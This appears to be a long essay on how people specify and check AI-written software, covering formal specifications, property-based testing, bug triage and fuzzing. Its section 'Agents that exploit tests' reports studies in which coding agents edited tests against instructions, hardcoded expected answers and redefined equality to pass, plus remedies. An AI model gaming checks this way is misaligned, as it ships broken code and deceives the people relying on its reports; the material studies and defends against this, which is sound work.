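A reference can't check qualities that the tests never compare. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that Carlini's compiler handled correct programs well but was very poor at detecting incorrect ones. At least one of its optimisations had no effect, although the code for it was there. Building Linux would reveal neither problem, because Linux is working code and a kernel can boot without being fast. Carlini also reports that the compiler's output was less efficient with all optimisations on than GCC's was with all of them off. GCC could have been the reference for speed too, but someone would have had to ask for that comparison and decide how much slower was acceptable.

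Regehr argues in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026) for constraining coding agents with automatic checks, because nobody can trust a model that has the option of doing something poorly. This is good advice for any quality a machine can measure, but people still have to list the qualities to check.

An existing program and its tests also can't specify how new features should behave. Bun (2026) reports that, for version 1.4, the team added 1,517 tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. Those tests can specify how Bun should handle a web request, since Node.js does that too, but not how Bun's tool for controlling a web browser should behave, because Node.js has no such tool.

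Earlier work also helped make the port easy to specify. Sumner began Bun in 2021, and its tests recorded five years of decisions about what it should do. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating such a rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on models without knowing how well it will go. Where another team has already written the suite, the method can be repeated quickly. By October, as Sumner reports in *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), Bun included a port of an existing checker for TypeScript programs that passed all of TypeScript's own conformance tests.

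The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks that dismissing the port because the agents had an oracle undervalues the achievement. Dix argues that AI can produce highly complex software for anyone who can "build a verification system and give proper direction". The compiler partly supports this, since Carlini had no old code to translate. But Carlini could use GCC, published test suites and a language that other people had spent decades defining. The file service has no comparable resources for shared folders.

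## Writing a new specification and checking that it says what was meant

Suppose the file service is adding a way for customers to reset forgotten passwords by email. It has no old version of this feature to copy, so somebody has to decide how it should behave. They start by writing one sentence in a planning document: "A password-reset link works once."

### One requirement at four levels

The sentence takes a minute to write and seconds to read, but it doesn't define "works". Some email systems open every link in a message to check it for malware. If opening the page uses up the link, customers who use those systems may be unable to reset their passwords. The sentence also leaves open whether a rejected password uses up the link, and whether requesting a second link cancels the first.

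Examples settle such questions one at a time:

1. A customer opens the link, closes the page, opens the link again and sets a new password. The service accepts it.
2. The customer tries to set another password with the same link. The service refuses.
3. A customer submits a password that is too short, then a longer one. The service refuses the first and accepts the second.
4. A customer requests two links and uses the older one. The service refuses.

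Support staff can read these as easily as developers can, and an agent can turn each one into a test. But a program could pass all four tests and still fail when a customer submits different passwords from two browser tabs at the same time.

Properties cover cases that nobody listed. One property is that each link changes a password at most once, whatever the sequence of requests, visits, submissions and crashes. A service that refused every link would satisfy it, so the company needs a second property, that a live link changes the password whenever the customer submits an acceptable one. Somebody then has to define "live". Here it means the service issued the link less than an hour ago, has not sent the customer a newer one, and has not yet changed a password through it. Somebody also has to choose the one-hour limit, because it was not in the original sentence.

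In formal logic, let R(*e*) mean that submission *e* changes the password. The two properties become rules that hold for all submissions *e* and *f*:

- R(*e*) ∧ R(*f*) ∧ link(*e*) = link(*f*) ⇒ *e* = *f*
- live(*e*) ∧ acceptable(*e*) ⇒ R(*e*)

Under the first rule, two successful submissions through the same link must be the same submission. A proof checker can establish that such rules hold for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. But small mistakes in writing a rule are hard to see. If the first rule ended in time(*e*) = time(*f*), it would allow two successful submissions at the same instant, which is the two-tab fault.

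The times below are rough guesses for this one requirement.

| Level | Time to write | Time to read | Who can check it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 1 minute | Seconds | Anyone | Readers understand it differently |
| Examples | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | Anyone | A case is missing |
| Properties | 1 to 2 hours | 10 minutes | A developer | A useless program satisfies them |
| Formal logic | A day | 1 hour | Somebody trained in it | A symbol or definition is wrong |

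Agents can draft all four, so the reading time increasingly matters more than the writing time.

### Abenhaïm's refactoring

In one recent project, an agent wrote the specification and a person only skimmed it. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to a coding assistant that has 717,725 lines of code in 3,648 files. Closing a session's panel used to kill the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, and the panel to reconnect to it when reopened, without losing or repeating any text. Much of the surrounding code relied on the panel staying open, and no existing test described the new behavior, whereas Bun's agents had a million assertions to satisfy.

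The work had five phases, and the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model:

| Phase | What the agent did | What Abenhaïm did |
|---|---|---|
| Ideate | Studied the request and the existing code | Wrote the prompt and confirmed the scope |
| Specify | Wrote a specification covering 110 files | Skimmed it |
| Refine, 14 rounds | Compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections | Restarted the agent each round, then froze the specification |
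| Code | Wrote the new code in under two and a half hours | Asked for three steps and confirmed each one |
| Verify, 17 rounds | Compared the new code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections | Accepted the corrections and restarted, until two rounds in a row found nothing |

The prompt described the problem, the result users should see and the details of a new stop button. It also instructed the agent to move the existing streaming code into a new general-purpose module. The agent had to work out the data types, the protocols and which operations could overlap in time. During refinement it noticed more dependencies, and the specification grew to cover 160 files. The final change touched 189 files, took three days including an earlier preparatory step, and cost $2,430 in model time. Nobody reviewed the code, and nobody ran the program until the last round of verification was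 over. The program then worked the first time, and the older unit tests still passed. Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions.

The 31 rounds of auditing made 201 corrections, but none of them compared the specification with what Abenhaïm wanted. Only the scoping exchange and the skim did that. After the release Abenhaïm revised one decision about the interface, and an audit against the specification can't find that kind of mistake. A closer reading of the 55-page specification would have been practical. It might take three or four hours, while reading the 23,663 lines added by the change would take about 118 hours at 200 lines an hour.

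The number of corrections did not fall steadily. Rounds 10 to 14 of verification produced three or four each, round 15 produced ten, and the last two produced none. Stopping at round 14 because the numbers looked low would have missed those ten. Two clean rounds by the same model are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the model can overlook the same mistake every time. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted library of proofs in statistics, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI reviewing its own work before a person found them by constructing counterexamples.

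This is a single case, and Abenhaïm designed the agent, operated it, and runs the company that distributes it. The code is private, so nobody else can repeat the work, although Abenhaïm has published more than 1,500 pages of session logs. The number of corrections is an estimate for five of the refinement rounds. Thirty sessions are also a light test for a feature full of timing problems. A fault that appears in one session in twenty would have about a one-in-five chance of not appearing in any of the thirty.

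Some of the human judgment came earlier, in the agent's standing instructions. These were about 250,000 characters long and included hundreds of rules that Abenhaïm had added after previous failures. Another team would have to write its own rules or do without them.

### Reading 25 lines in place of the code

When a specification is written in prose, a model has to read it and judge whether the code matches. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes having AI translate informal requests into specifications that a machine can check. In Lahiri's example, a user asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, leaving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every repeated number, leaving 1, 3, 4. An AI that writes code directly picks one of these, and the user may never notice there was a choice.

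Teams would choose how much to formalize. An internal tool might need only a few tests at the points most open to misunderstanding. More demanding projects could add conditions that the program checks as it runs, or logical rules for a proof checker. The most formal specifications are complete enough for a tool to generate the code from them. The 3DGen system has done this for programs that read 20 standard network formats. Lahiri says most of the evidence so far comes from benchmark problems, and lists software with side effects and simultaneous operations as unsolved. Lahiri's main worry is that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

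Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, goes further and proposes that engineers stop reading code. The agent would write the code and a proof, a small proof checker would check the proof, and the engineer would read a formal specification of around 25 lines. In one example, a program that routes messages, the reviewer reads 15 lines of specification and skips 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof. Reading the skipped lines at 200 lines an hour would take almost eight hours. Reading the specification would take 45 minutes even at 20 lines an hour.

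Hickey made up the router's figures to show how the process would work, and the claimed saving of over 90% of human attention is an estimate. An experiment on how well people understand such specifications has not yet been run. In measurements on five components written in Rust, having the agent specify and verify its own code cost up to 2.9 times as much. The reader also has to trust the definitions behind the 15 lines, just as a reader of the password rules has to trust the definition of "live".

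### How often formal specifications are wrong

Mathematics is a fair test of whether experts can spot errors in short formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main results of 50 papers into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They wrote the statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true.

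So careful experts missed errors in more than a fifth of the statements, even with a published text to compare them with. The file service has no such text for password resets. However, the AI audits found the errors the experts had missed, and nobody had found another by early October, about six weeks after release. People and AI audits seem to miss different errors, which is a good reason to use both.

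*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of Lean statements, had a similar problem. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven errors shifted the meaning slightly, four made the problem impossible to prove, and three made it weaker than intended. Firsching and colleagues sort such errors by where they arise. The translator may misstate a clear sentence, the sentence may leave something out, or the sentence itself may be wrong. For the reset link, these errors would be a wrong symbol in the logic, the undefined word "works", and a company asking for the wrong thing.

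The Lean proof of Erdős problem 124 shows that the source of a specification can itself be wrong. In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, proved a statement that appeared to settle a decades-old open question from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was correct, but Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, pointed out in Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and Aristotle had proved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Erdős had omitted a key condition, and without it the answer followed from a known result. The Lean statement also included an extra condition by mistake, though Aristotle's proof didn't need it. A proof checker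 could not have detected these problems, because it only checks that the proof fits the statement.

Software with formal proofs has similar gaps. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several machines. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

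- Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools. One tool reported that any program was correct if the prover crashed.
- Two were in specifications.

One of the faulty specifications belonged to IronFleet, a system from Microsoft Research. A network can deliver the same request twice, so IronFleet's server discards duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't require the server to execute each request only once.

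The proofs were still valuable. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. Such protocols are hard to get right, and users of four unproved systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Hickey's proposal therefore looks sound for whatever the specification covers. There is much weaker evidence that a person reading 25 lines will notice what is missing from them.

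### Testing a specification

A team can test a specification much as it tests code, and can start before any code exists. The easiest method for the user is to judge concrete examples. TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, chooses them as follows:

1. A model writes several programs for the same request.
2. The system looks for inputs on which the programs give different outputs.
3. It shows the user one such input with a possible output, and asks whether it is right.
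4. It discards the programs that disagree with the answer, and keeps the approved examples as tests.

TiCoder asks the user about behavior on which candidate programs differ. For password resets, some programs would use up the link when the customer opens the page and others when the customer sets a password. The user can settle which is intended by answering one question, without any knowledge of code. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark tasks. TiCoder also misses any ambiguity that all the candidate programs resolve in the same way.

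Examples can also test the logic. Lahiri suggests two measures. A specification is sound on a set of examples if it accepts the right outcome in each. Its completeness is the share of wrong outcomes that it rejects. The two password rules accept the right outcome in all four examples above. To measure completeness, reverse the final outcome in each:

1. The service refuses a live link. The second rule rejects this.
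2. The service accepts a link that has already changed a password. The first rule rejects this.
3. The service refuses an acceptable password after a short one. The second rule rejects this.
4. The service accepts the older of two links. Neither rule rejects this.

The score is three out of four. The rules require live links to work, but they never forbid the others from working. A single rule repairs this:

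R(*e*) ⇔ live(*e*) ∧ acceptable(*e*)

A submission now changes the password if and only if the link is live and the new password is acceptable. The rule about using a link twice is no longer needed, because a link that has changed a password isn't live. Lahiri describes the same mistake in a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

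Seeded faults can reveal gaps that the examples miss. The team deliberately breaks the program and checks that the specification rejects it. None of the four examples involves an expired link, so a version whose links never expire would be a useful fault to seed. That version passes the original two rules but fails the repaired one. Fonseca and colleagues automated this by disabling random pieces of IronFleet's code. Their tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to switch off duplicate removal without breaking the proof. The attempts take little effort, but a person has to judge each change that still passes the proof, since some will be harmless.

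Hickey would run several of these checks automatically before a person sees the specification. One check requires proof that at least one real case satisfies the specification, which exposes contradictory conditions. In another, a separate agent writes examples from the original request and checks that the specification implies them. That agent can also misread the request, so the user should still look at a few of the examples.

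A proof that keeps failing may also be a sign of a bad specification. In the three cases from *AI4SLT*, the agent repeatedly failed to complete the proof and proposed ever larger rewrites, but the statement itself was false. The paper recommends rechecking the statement whenever an agent gets stuck.

### Agents that exploit tests

People who build from a vague specification usually fill the gaps with common sense. Coding agents sometimes look for the easiest way to pass the tests instead. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of a set of realistic, multi-file tasks in which one expected result had been changed, compared with 2.9% of short, single-function tasks.

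Some agents edited the tests after the researchers told them not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still design their checks to prevent cheating. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated proof, rules out answers that change a definition the problem depends on, since such a change could make the problem trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which covers a set of open Erdős problems, keeps a trusted copy of each statement out of the agent's reach and accepts only a proof of exactly that statement. Bloom also checked every statement that AI had translated for the project.

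This behavior weakens one of the main arguments for specifications. Fonseca and colleagues note that a proved component fails only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier misses it. Suppose one program in 50 accepts expired links by accident, and one specification in 20 fails to forbid it. If the mistakes are independent, both occur in one project in 1,000. But an agent that keeps trying until the checks pass may settle on whatever the specification fails to forbid. If accepting expired links is the easiest way to pass, the fault could appear in close to one project in 20. Gaps that were tolerable when careful people wrote the code may therefore be too risky with such an agent.

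Having agents also write the tests can make this worse. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of software researchers, warns that agents can produce large test suites that look thorough but confirm incorrect behavior.

Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.
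- Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from using other tricks.
- Stricter instructions, which told the agent to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, cut GPT-5's rate on one set of short tasks from 92% to 1%. Another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated on 33%.
- Letting the agent stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate on the larger tasks from 54% to 9%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

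The last remedy takes human time, because somebody has to answer each request. That time is probably well spent, since a conflict between a test and the instructions often means the specification is wrong.

A practical compromise is to give the building agents some tests and hide others. For password resets, the agents could work with the four examples while somebody else writes further scenarios from the original request. One scenario might have a customer submit from two tabs at once, and another might have the service crash just after changing the password. The team should keep these files where the agents can't read them. It also has to replace a scenario once an agent has seen its details in a failure report, because the agent can then write code for that case alone.

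For this requirement, a person might spend half an hour on the examples, twenty minutes answering questions about ambiguous cases, an hour reading the logic, half an hour on seeded faults and an hour on hidden scenarios. The total is three hours and twenty minutes, a little under the four hours per requirement assumed in the earlier estimate. Skipping everything after the examples would save nearly three hours, but the company might then release a service whose reset links never expire.

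## Property tests: choosing properties and judging failures

AI agents can now choose properties, such as "each reset link changes a password at most once", and write the tests for them. People still have to decide which failures are real faults, and sometimes they can't tell from the code alone.

### Running a property test

The file service splits each upload into chunks before storing it. The test below uses Hypothesis, the leading property-testing tool for Python, to check the service's `split` function:

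```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.binary(), st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=50))
def test_chunks_rebuild_the_file(contents, size):
    chunks = split(contents, size)
    assert b"".join(chunks) == contents
```

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a property. Here, joining the chunks in order must give back the original file, and the last line checks this.
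2. Describe the inputs. The line beginning `@given` asks for any sequence of bytes and any chunk size from 1 to 50.
3. Run the test. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default.
4. Shrink the failure. When an input fails, Hypothesis searches for a smaller one that also fails.
5. Decide whether the code, the property or the description of the inputs is wrong.

Suppose a bug makes `split` return the first chunk over and over. The first failure might involve 300 random bytes, but shrinking reduces it to two different bytes and a chunk size of 1, which makes the mistake easy to see. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent found the same bug in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud. A function for splitting dictionaries kept returning the first piece, and the shrunk failure was a dictionary with two entries. The toolkit's maintainers accepted a fix.

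The fifth step is harder to automate. If the test had allowed a chunk size of 0, it would probably have failed on that too. Somebody would then have to know whether the service promises to accept 0. If it doesn't, the test's description of the inputs is wrong.

### Properties that need an expert

Several common kinds of property require little knowledge of what the program is for:

| Kind of property | Example | What its writer has to know |
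|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Unpacking a packed folder gives back the same files | Which functions undo each other |
| Invariant | Sorting a folder keeps the same files in it | What the operation must not change |
| Idempotence | Synchronising twice in a row changes nothing the second time | That repeating the operation should have no effect |
| Metamorphic relation | Adding a word to a search never adds results | How a change in the input should affect the output |
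| Domain rule | A shared file counts only against its owner's storage limit | What the company decided about limits |

An agent can often work out the first four from function names and documentation. It can test the last one only if somebody has written the decision down. Needing expert knowledge from textbooks is less of an obstacle. In statistics, samples from the Wald distribution should never be negative. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built tested this in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, and found that it sometimes returned negative samples.

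Thinking of properties is hard even for people who like the method. Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, interviewed developers at Jane Street, a trading firm that uses property tests heavily. In 16 of the 30 interviews, developers said writing specifications slowed them down. One thought the most common failure was not knowing which properties to test. Another could tell at a glance whether an example's output was acceptable, but found it very difficult to turn that judgment into a rule. Hidden state, which lets the same call give different results at different times, made the right rules harder to identify.

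The developers therefore mostly used property tests where a property was obvious. Seventeen described comparing a program with a reference version, and 11 described round trips. *Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in open-source projects, where 30% of 367 tests compared results with a trusted implementation. Most of the Jane Street developers were already comfortable with property tests, so newcomers probably struggle more.

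Describing the inputs is also tedious, because random text is almost never a valid postal address or database query. Agents help a lot with this. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote generators that produced valid database queries, job schedules and C++ programs.

Some documented properties are hard to test because the program doesn't show the relevant behavior. The manual for cronie, a Unix job scheduler, explains which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie never prints how it read a line. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so the agent wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. Cronie would then report an error only if it read that line as another setting.

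### What 984 bug reports contained

Maaz and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 carry out all five steps on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read each module's code and documentation, proposed properties the code was meant to have, tested them, and tried to discard false alarms before reporting anything. The runs cost $5,474 in model fees and produced 984 bug reports.

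Two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 reports separately and then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that 28 (56%) were valid bugs and that 16 of those (32% of the sample) were worth reporting to the package's maintainers. The other 12 were too minor to report. With a sample this small, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%.

The sample also came from the top 80% of reports, as ranked by a model, so the share among all 984 is probably lower. If the bottom 20% contained no valid bugs, the overall share would be 45%.

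Before their discussion, the two researchers often disagreed. A standard measure of agreement is κ (kappa), which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score κ is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Here it was 0.31. If each rater had called 56% of the reports valid, chance alone would make them agree on 0.56² + 0.44², or about 51% of reports. A κ of 0.31 would then mean that they agreed on about 66%, or 33 of the 50. If a team gives each report to one person, the verdict will quite often depend on who that person is.

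Agreeing on criteria before judging failures may help. Naziri and colleagues ran the same kind of agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs. They first decided that a failure would count as real if it broke documented behavior, exposed a security defect, or showed two implementations differing on something that both specify. Their agreement was κ = 0.69. They were judging different failures, which may have been easier, but writing down criteria is still worth doing because it takes so little time.

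Only 9 of the 30 sampled failures from the agent's tests were real. In a separate search for bugs, another agent discarded false alarms and merged duplicates, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reported bugs and rejected 3, and the other 68 were awaiting a response. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes or hangs, and the rest were wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes would have missed.

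### When only the maintainers know

The agent built by Maaz and colleagues tested the property that the Easter dates calculated by the python-dateutil package always fall on a Sunday. It reported a violation for 2480, when one method returned 19 April, a Friday. According to the documentation of dateutil's *easter*, that method uses the Julian calendar, whereas Python's weekday function uses the Gregorian. The Julian date 19 April 2480 is 5 May in the Gregorian calendar, which is a Sunday. Another of the package's methods did return 5 May, and the agent reported that as a bug too, on the false assumption that Easter never falls in May.

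The maintainers replied that the Julian result was intended, but agreed it was confusing. They could reasonably have decided the opposite, since the function returns an ordinary Python date, which people are likely to treat as Gregorian.

The requests package, which programs use to fetch web pages, has a class called LookupDict. Its name and its parent class suggest that it works like a Python dictionary, so the agent tested whether it does. It doesn't, because a program can store a value in it under a new name and get nothing back when it looks that name up. A user, michal-klimek, had already complained about this on GitHub, quoting an earlier comment from the project that LookupDict "absolutely includes all of the dict methods". A maintainer answered that it was not meant to work like a dictionary. The project had given two different accounts of what the class was for, and an agent that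 found only the first would have had good reason to report a bug.

When agents wrote the program, there may be no maintainer who remembers what it was meant to do. In that case, the best record is the document the agents worked from. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, tested 25 applications that agents had built from written requirements. They compared two testing agents, both running Opus 5. One wrote down properties from the requirements before it opened the code, and the other saw only the code. The first found 126 candidate bugs and the second 113. Of the 169 distinct candidates, 99 were found by only one agent. A model judged whether the bugs were real, and people who checked 25 of its judgments agreed with all of them.

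One of the applications was a chat service. Under its requirements, a member with the right permission can remove anyone who doesn't outrank them, including someone of equal rank. The code contained this rule twice, once to decide whether to show the "remove" button and once to carry out the removal, and the two copies treated equal ranks differently. Both testing agents found the mismatch, but the one that had seen only the code proposed changing the correct copy, which would have made the test pass while leaving the program in violation of its requirements.

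In another application, if two people saved changes to the same project at the same moment, the service would confirm both saves and lose one. The agent that saw only the code missed this, because nothing in the code indicated that it was meant to handle simultaneous saves. The requirements included a rule that history is only ever added to, which was enough to write a test from.

A team should probably use both methods. Working from the requirements was better for finding features that behaved wrongly, and working from the code was better for finding malformed inputs the program failed to handle. But the requirements in this experiment were thorough, and Shukla and colleagues expect the requirements-based method to do worse with thin or outdated ones.

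### The triage hours

Assuming a person needs half an hour to judge each report, judging all 984 would take 492 hours, slightly more than one person works in a twelve-week quarter. At $100 an hour, judging the reports would cost $49,200, about nine times as much as producing them.

Half an hour may be too little for unfamiliar code. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a later round of testing in which three paid experts reviewed the most serious reports, spending an average of one hour per bug. The researchers dropped any report that an expert doubted, then checked the rest themselves.

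Ranking the reports reduces the time people spend per valid bug. After judging the first 50 reports, the researchers wrote a better scoring guide and had the model score all 984 reports out of 15. Of the 21 that got full marks, 18 were valid, and 17 of those were worth reporting. At half an hour each, reading the 21 takes 10.5 hours, or 35 minutes per valid bug. Without the ranking, 56% of reports are valid, so each valid bug would take about 54 minutes.

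This shortcut leaves the other 963 reports unread. If 56% of the top 80% are valid, there are about 440 valid bugs, of which more than 400 remain unread. Around 235 of those unread bugs would be worth reporting. The shortcut is an excellent use of a day or two for somebody improving other people's packages, but a company deciding whether its own service is fit to release would miss most of the evidence. A sensible compromise is to read down the ranking in batches of 20 or so, and stop when a batch contains too few valid bugs to justify the ten hours it takes.

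### Bugs that the agents miss

Triage covers only the bugs that some property exposed. To measure how many bugs agents miss, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and divided them into 100 problems. Agents had to find the bugs by writing property tests, with each library's documentation as the only statement of correct behavior. A bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug present and passed with it removed.

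The models in the main comparison, released up to April 2026, found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. None found every bug in more than 67% of the problems. Opus 5 later reached 88% with the method Shukla and colleagues propose, and 85% with the older method. Maaz and colleagues report that the tests in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) captured at most 21% of documented properties. Although that is a different measure, models have clearly improved since 2023.

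When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models, for a test that fails, it usually stopped after exposing one bug and found 39% of the bugs overall. It found 81% when they told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation. Whoever sets up the agent should therefore ask it to test every documented rule, which takes one sentence.

These scores provide little information about triage. Jing and colleagues chose bugs that break a documented rule, so the benchmark contains nothing like the Easter case. The scores also count bugs found but not false alarms.

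### Properties that pass without testing anything

A property test passes if the tool finds no failing input, even when the test could never have failed. For example, the Easter test printed in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* runs its checks inside a block that ignores every error, including a failed check, so it passes whatever date the package returns. In another run, the agent noticed it had made this mistake, removed the block and found a bug.

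Other tests never reach the case that matters. Suppose a test of the file service's recycle bin deletes one file, tries to restore another, and checks the contents only if the restore succeeds. If it picks both names at random from 10,000, they match on average once in 10,000 tries. A run of 100 inputs would then have a 99% chance of checking nothing, and the report would still show a pass.

Agents cause a similar problem when they narrow the inputs to avoid false alarms. In a sample of bugs missed by agents instructed to write property tests, Jing and colleagues attributed 31% of the misses to filters that discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% to ranges that didn't include them. Naziri and colleagues describe an agent that reported a real failure in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but left a final test that no longer generated the failing call, so anyone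 who had only the test would have believed that the function worked.

A property can also be too weak, as the first password rule was. Maaz and colleagues explain the method with a sorting test that checks only the order of the numbers, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

Four checks catch most of these problems:

1. Seed faults, as for a specification, and confirm that the test fails. For `split`, drop the last chunk, and then try a version that returns nothing at all.
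2. Read about 20 of the generated inputs and ask whether they look like what customers would send.
3. Count how many inputs the test discarded and how many times it reached its final check.
4. List the inputs that the test excludes, and ask whether a customer could produce any of them.

People often skip these checks. Of the 30 Jane Street developers Goldstein and colleagues interviewed, 11 said they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. Three of the 11 stopped improving a property once it had caught a couple of bugs. Seven of the 30 had deliberately broken their code to test a property, and eight had looked at sample inputs.

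Agents can do the seeding and counting, so a person only has to read the results. Assuming this takes ten minutes per property, 100 new properties would take about 17 hours, less than a tenth of the 200 hours that people spend specifying the file service in a quarter.

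## Fuzzing and automated bug search: sorting the findings

Fuzzing needs far less specification than property testing, because it looks only for crashes and memory errors. Most of the human work goes into sorting and fixing what it finds.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of the code each input reaches and build new inputs from the ones that reached somewhere new. To fuzz the code that unpacks customers' zip archives, the file service would proceed as follows:

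1. A developer or an agent writes a fuzz harness that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the unpacking function.
2. The build tools add code that records which branches of the program run. They also add a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't.
3. Somebody supplies a few ordinary archives as starting inputs.
4. The fuzzer picks a saved input and changes it, for example by flipping bits or splicing in part of another input.
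5. It runs the harness on the result. If the new input reached a new branch, the fuzzer saves it for further changes.
6. If the program crashes, hangs or trips the sanitizer, the fuzzer saves the input as a finding.
7. The fuzzer goes back to step 4, often thousands of times a second.

Recording coverage lets a fuzzer find some inputs with far fewer guesses. A zip archive normally begins with four fixed bytes, and four random bytes match them about once in 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, tries. If the code checks one byte at a time, each correct byte reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. It needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all, not counting changes to other parts of the file. If the code compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new branch, which is one reason to start the fuzzer with real archives.

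People also decide which code to test first. The unpacking code is an obvious choice because strangers can upload anything. The code that reads the company's own settings file matters less, since anybody who can edit that file already controls the service. Decisions like these make up a threat model, which states what an attacker controls and what they must not be able to do.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla asks a model to look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, a process with few privileges that runs web pages. Mozilla assumes that the attacker has already taken over this process, so the model may edit Firefox's source code, but only code that runs inside the sandbox. Without that limit, the model could "escape" by editing the code that confines it, and somebody would have to throw the finding away.

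### Having AI write the fuzz harness

A harness has to call the code the way a real program would. If the unpacking function requires a file name and the harness doesn't pass one, the resulting crash is caused by a bug in the harness. In the past, developers who knew the code wrote harnesses by hand, so large parts of many programs had no harness.

Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, began using language models to write harnesses in 2023. The model drafts a harness, corrects it until it compiles, then runs it and fixes obvious mistakes. In November 2024, Google reported that harnesses written or improved by AI had found 26 vulnerabilities, meaning faults an attacker could exploit. One of them, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades.

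DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested more of the process in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source programs. They found 54 bugs that the organisers had planted, patched 43 of them, and found 18 more that nobody had planted. The organisers supplied the harnesses, so the final did not test how well the systems could choose what to attack.

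By 2026, agents could often do without a conventional harness. Mozilla built its system on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. Each agent searches one assigned file, and when it suspects a bug, it writes and runs a test case to confirm it. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. An agent that can run tests drops suspected bugs that it can't reproduce.

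Agents also find bugs that fuzzers miss. One Firefox bug, which fuzzers had missed for years, required a table with more than 65,535 rows and a particular setting on one cell, which together overflowed a 16-bit number. Random changes are unlikely to produce that combination, but someone who reads the code can see the limit and deliberately exceed it.

### From a finding to a released fix

Suppose the fuzzer finds an archive that makes the unpacking code write past the end of its memory. Several steps separate that finding from a fix on the customers' machines:

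| Step | What machines can do | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
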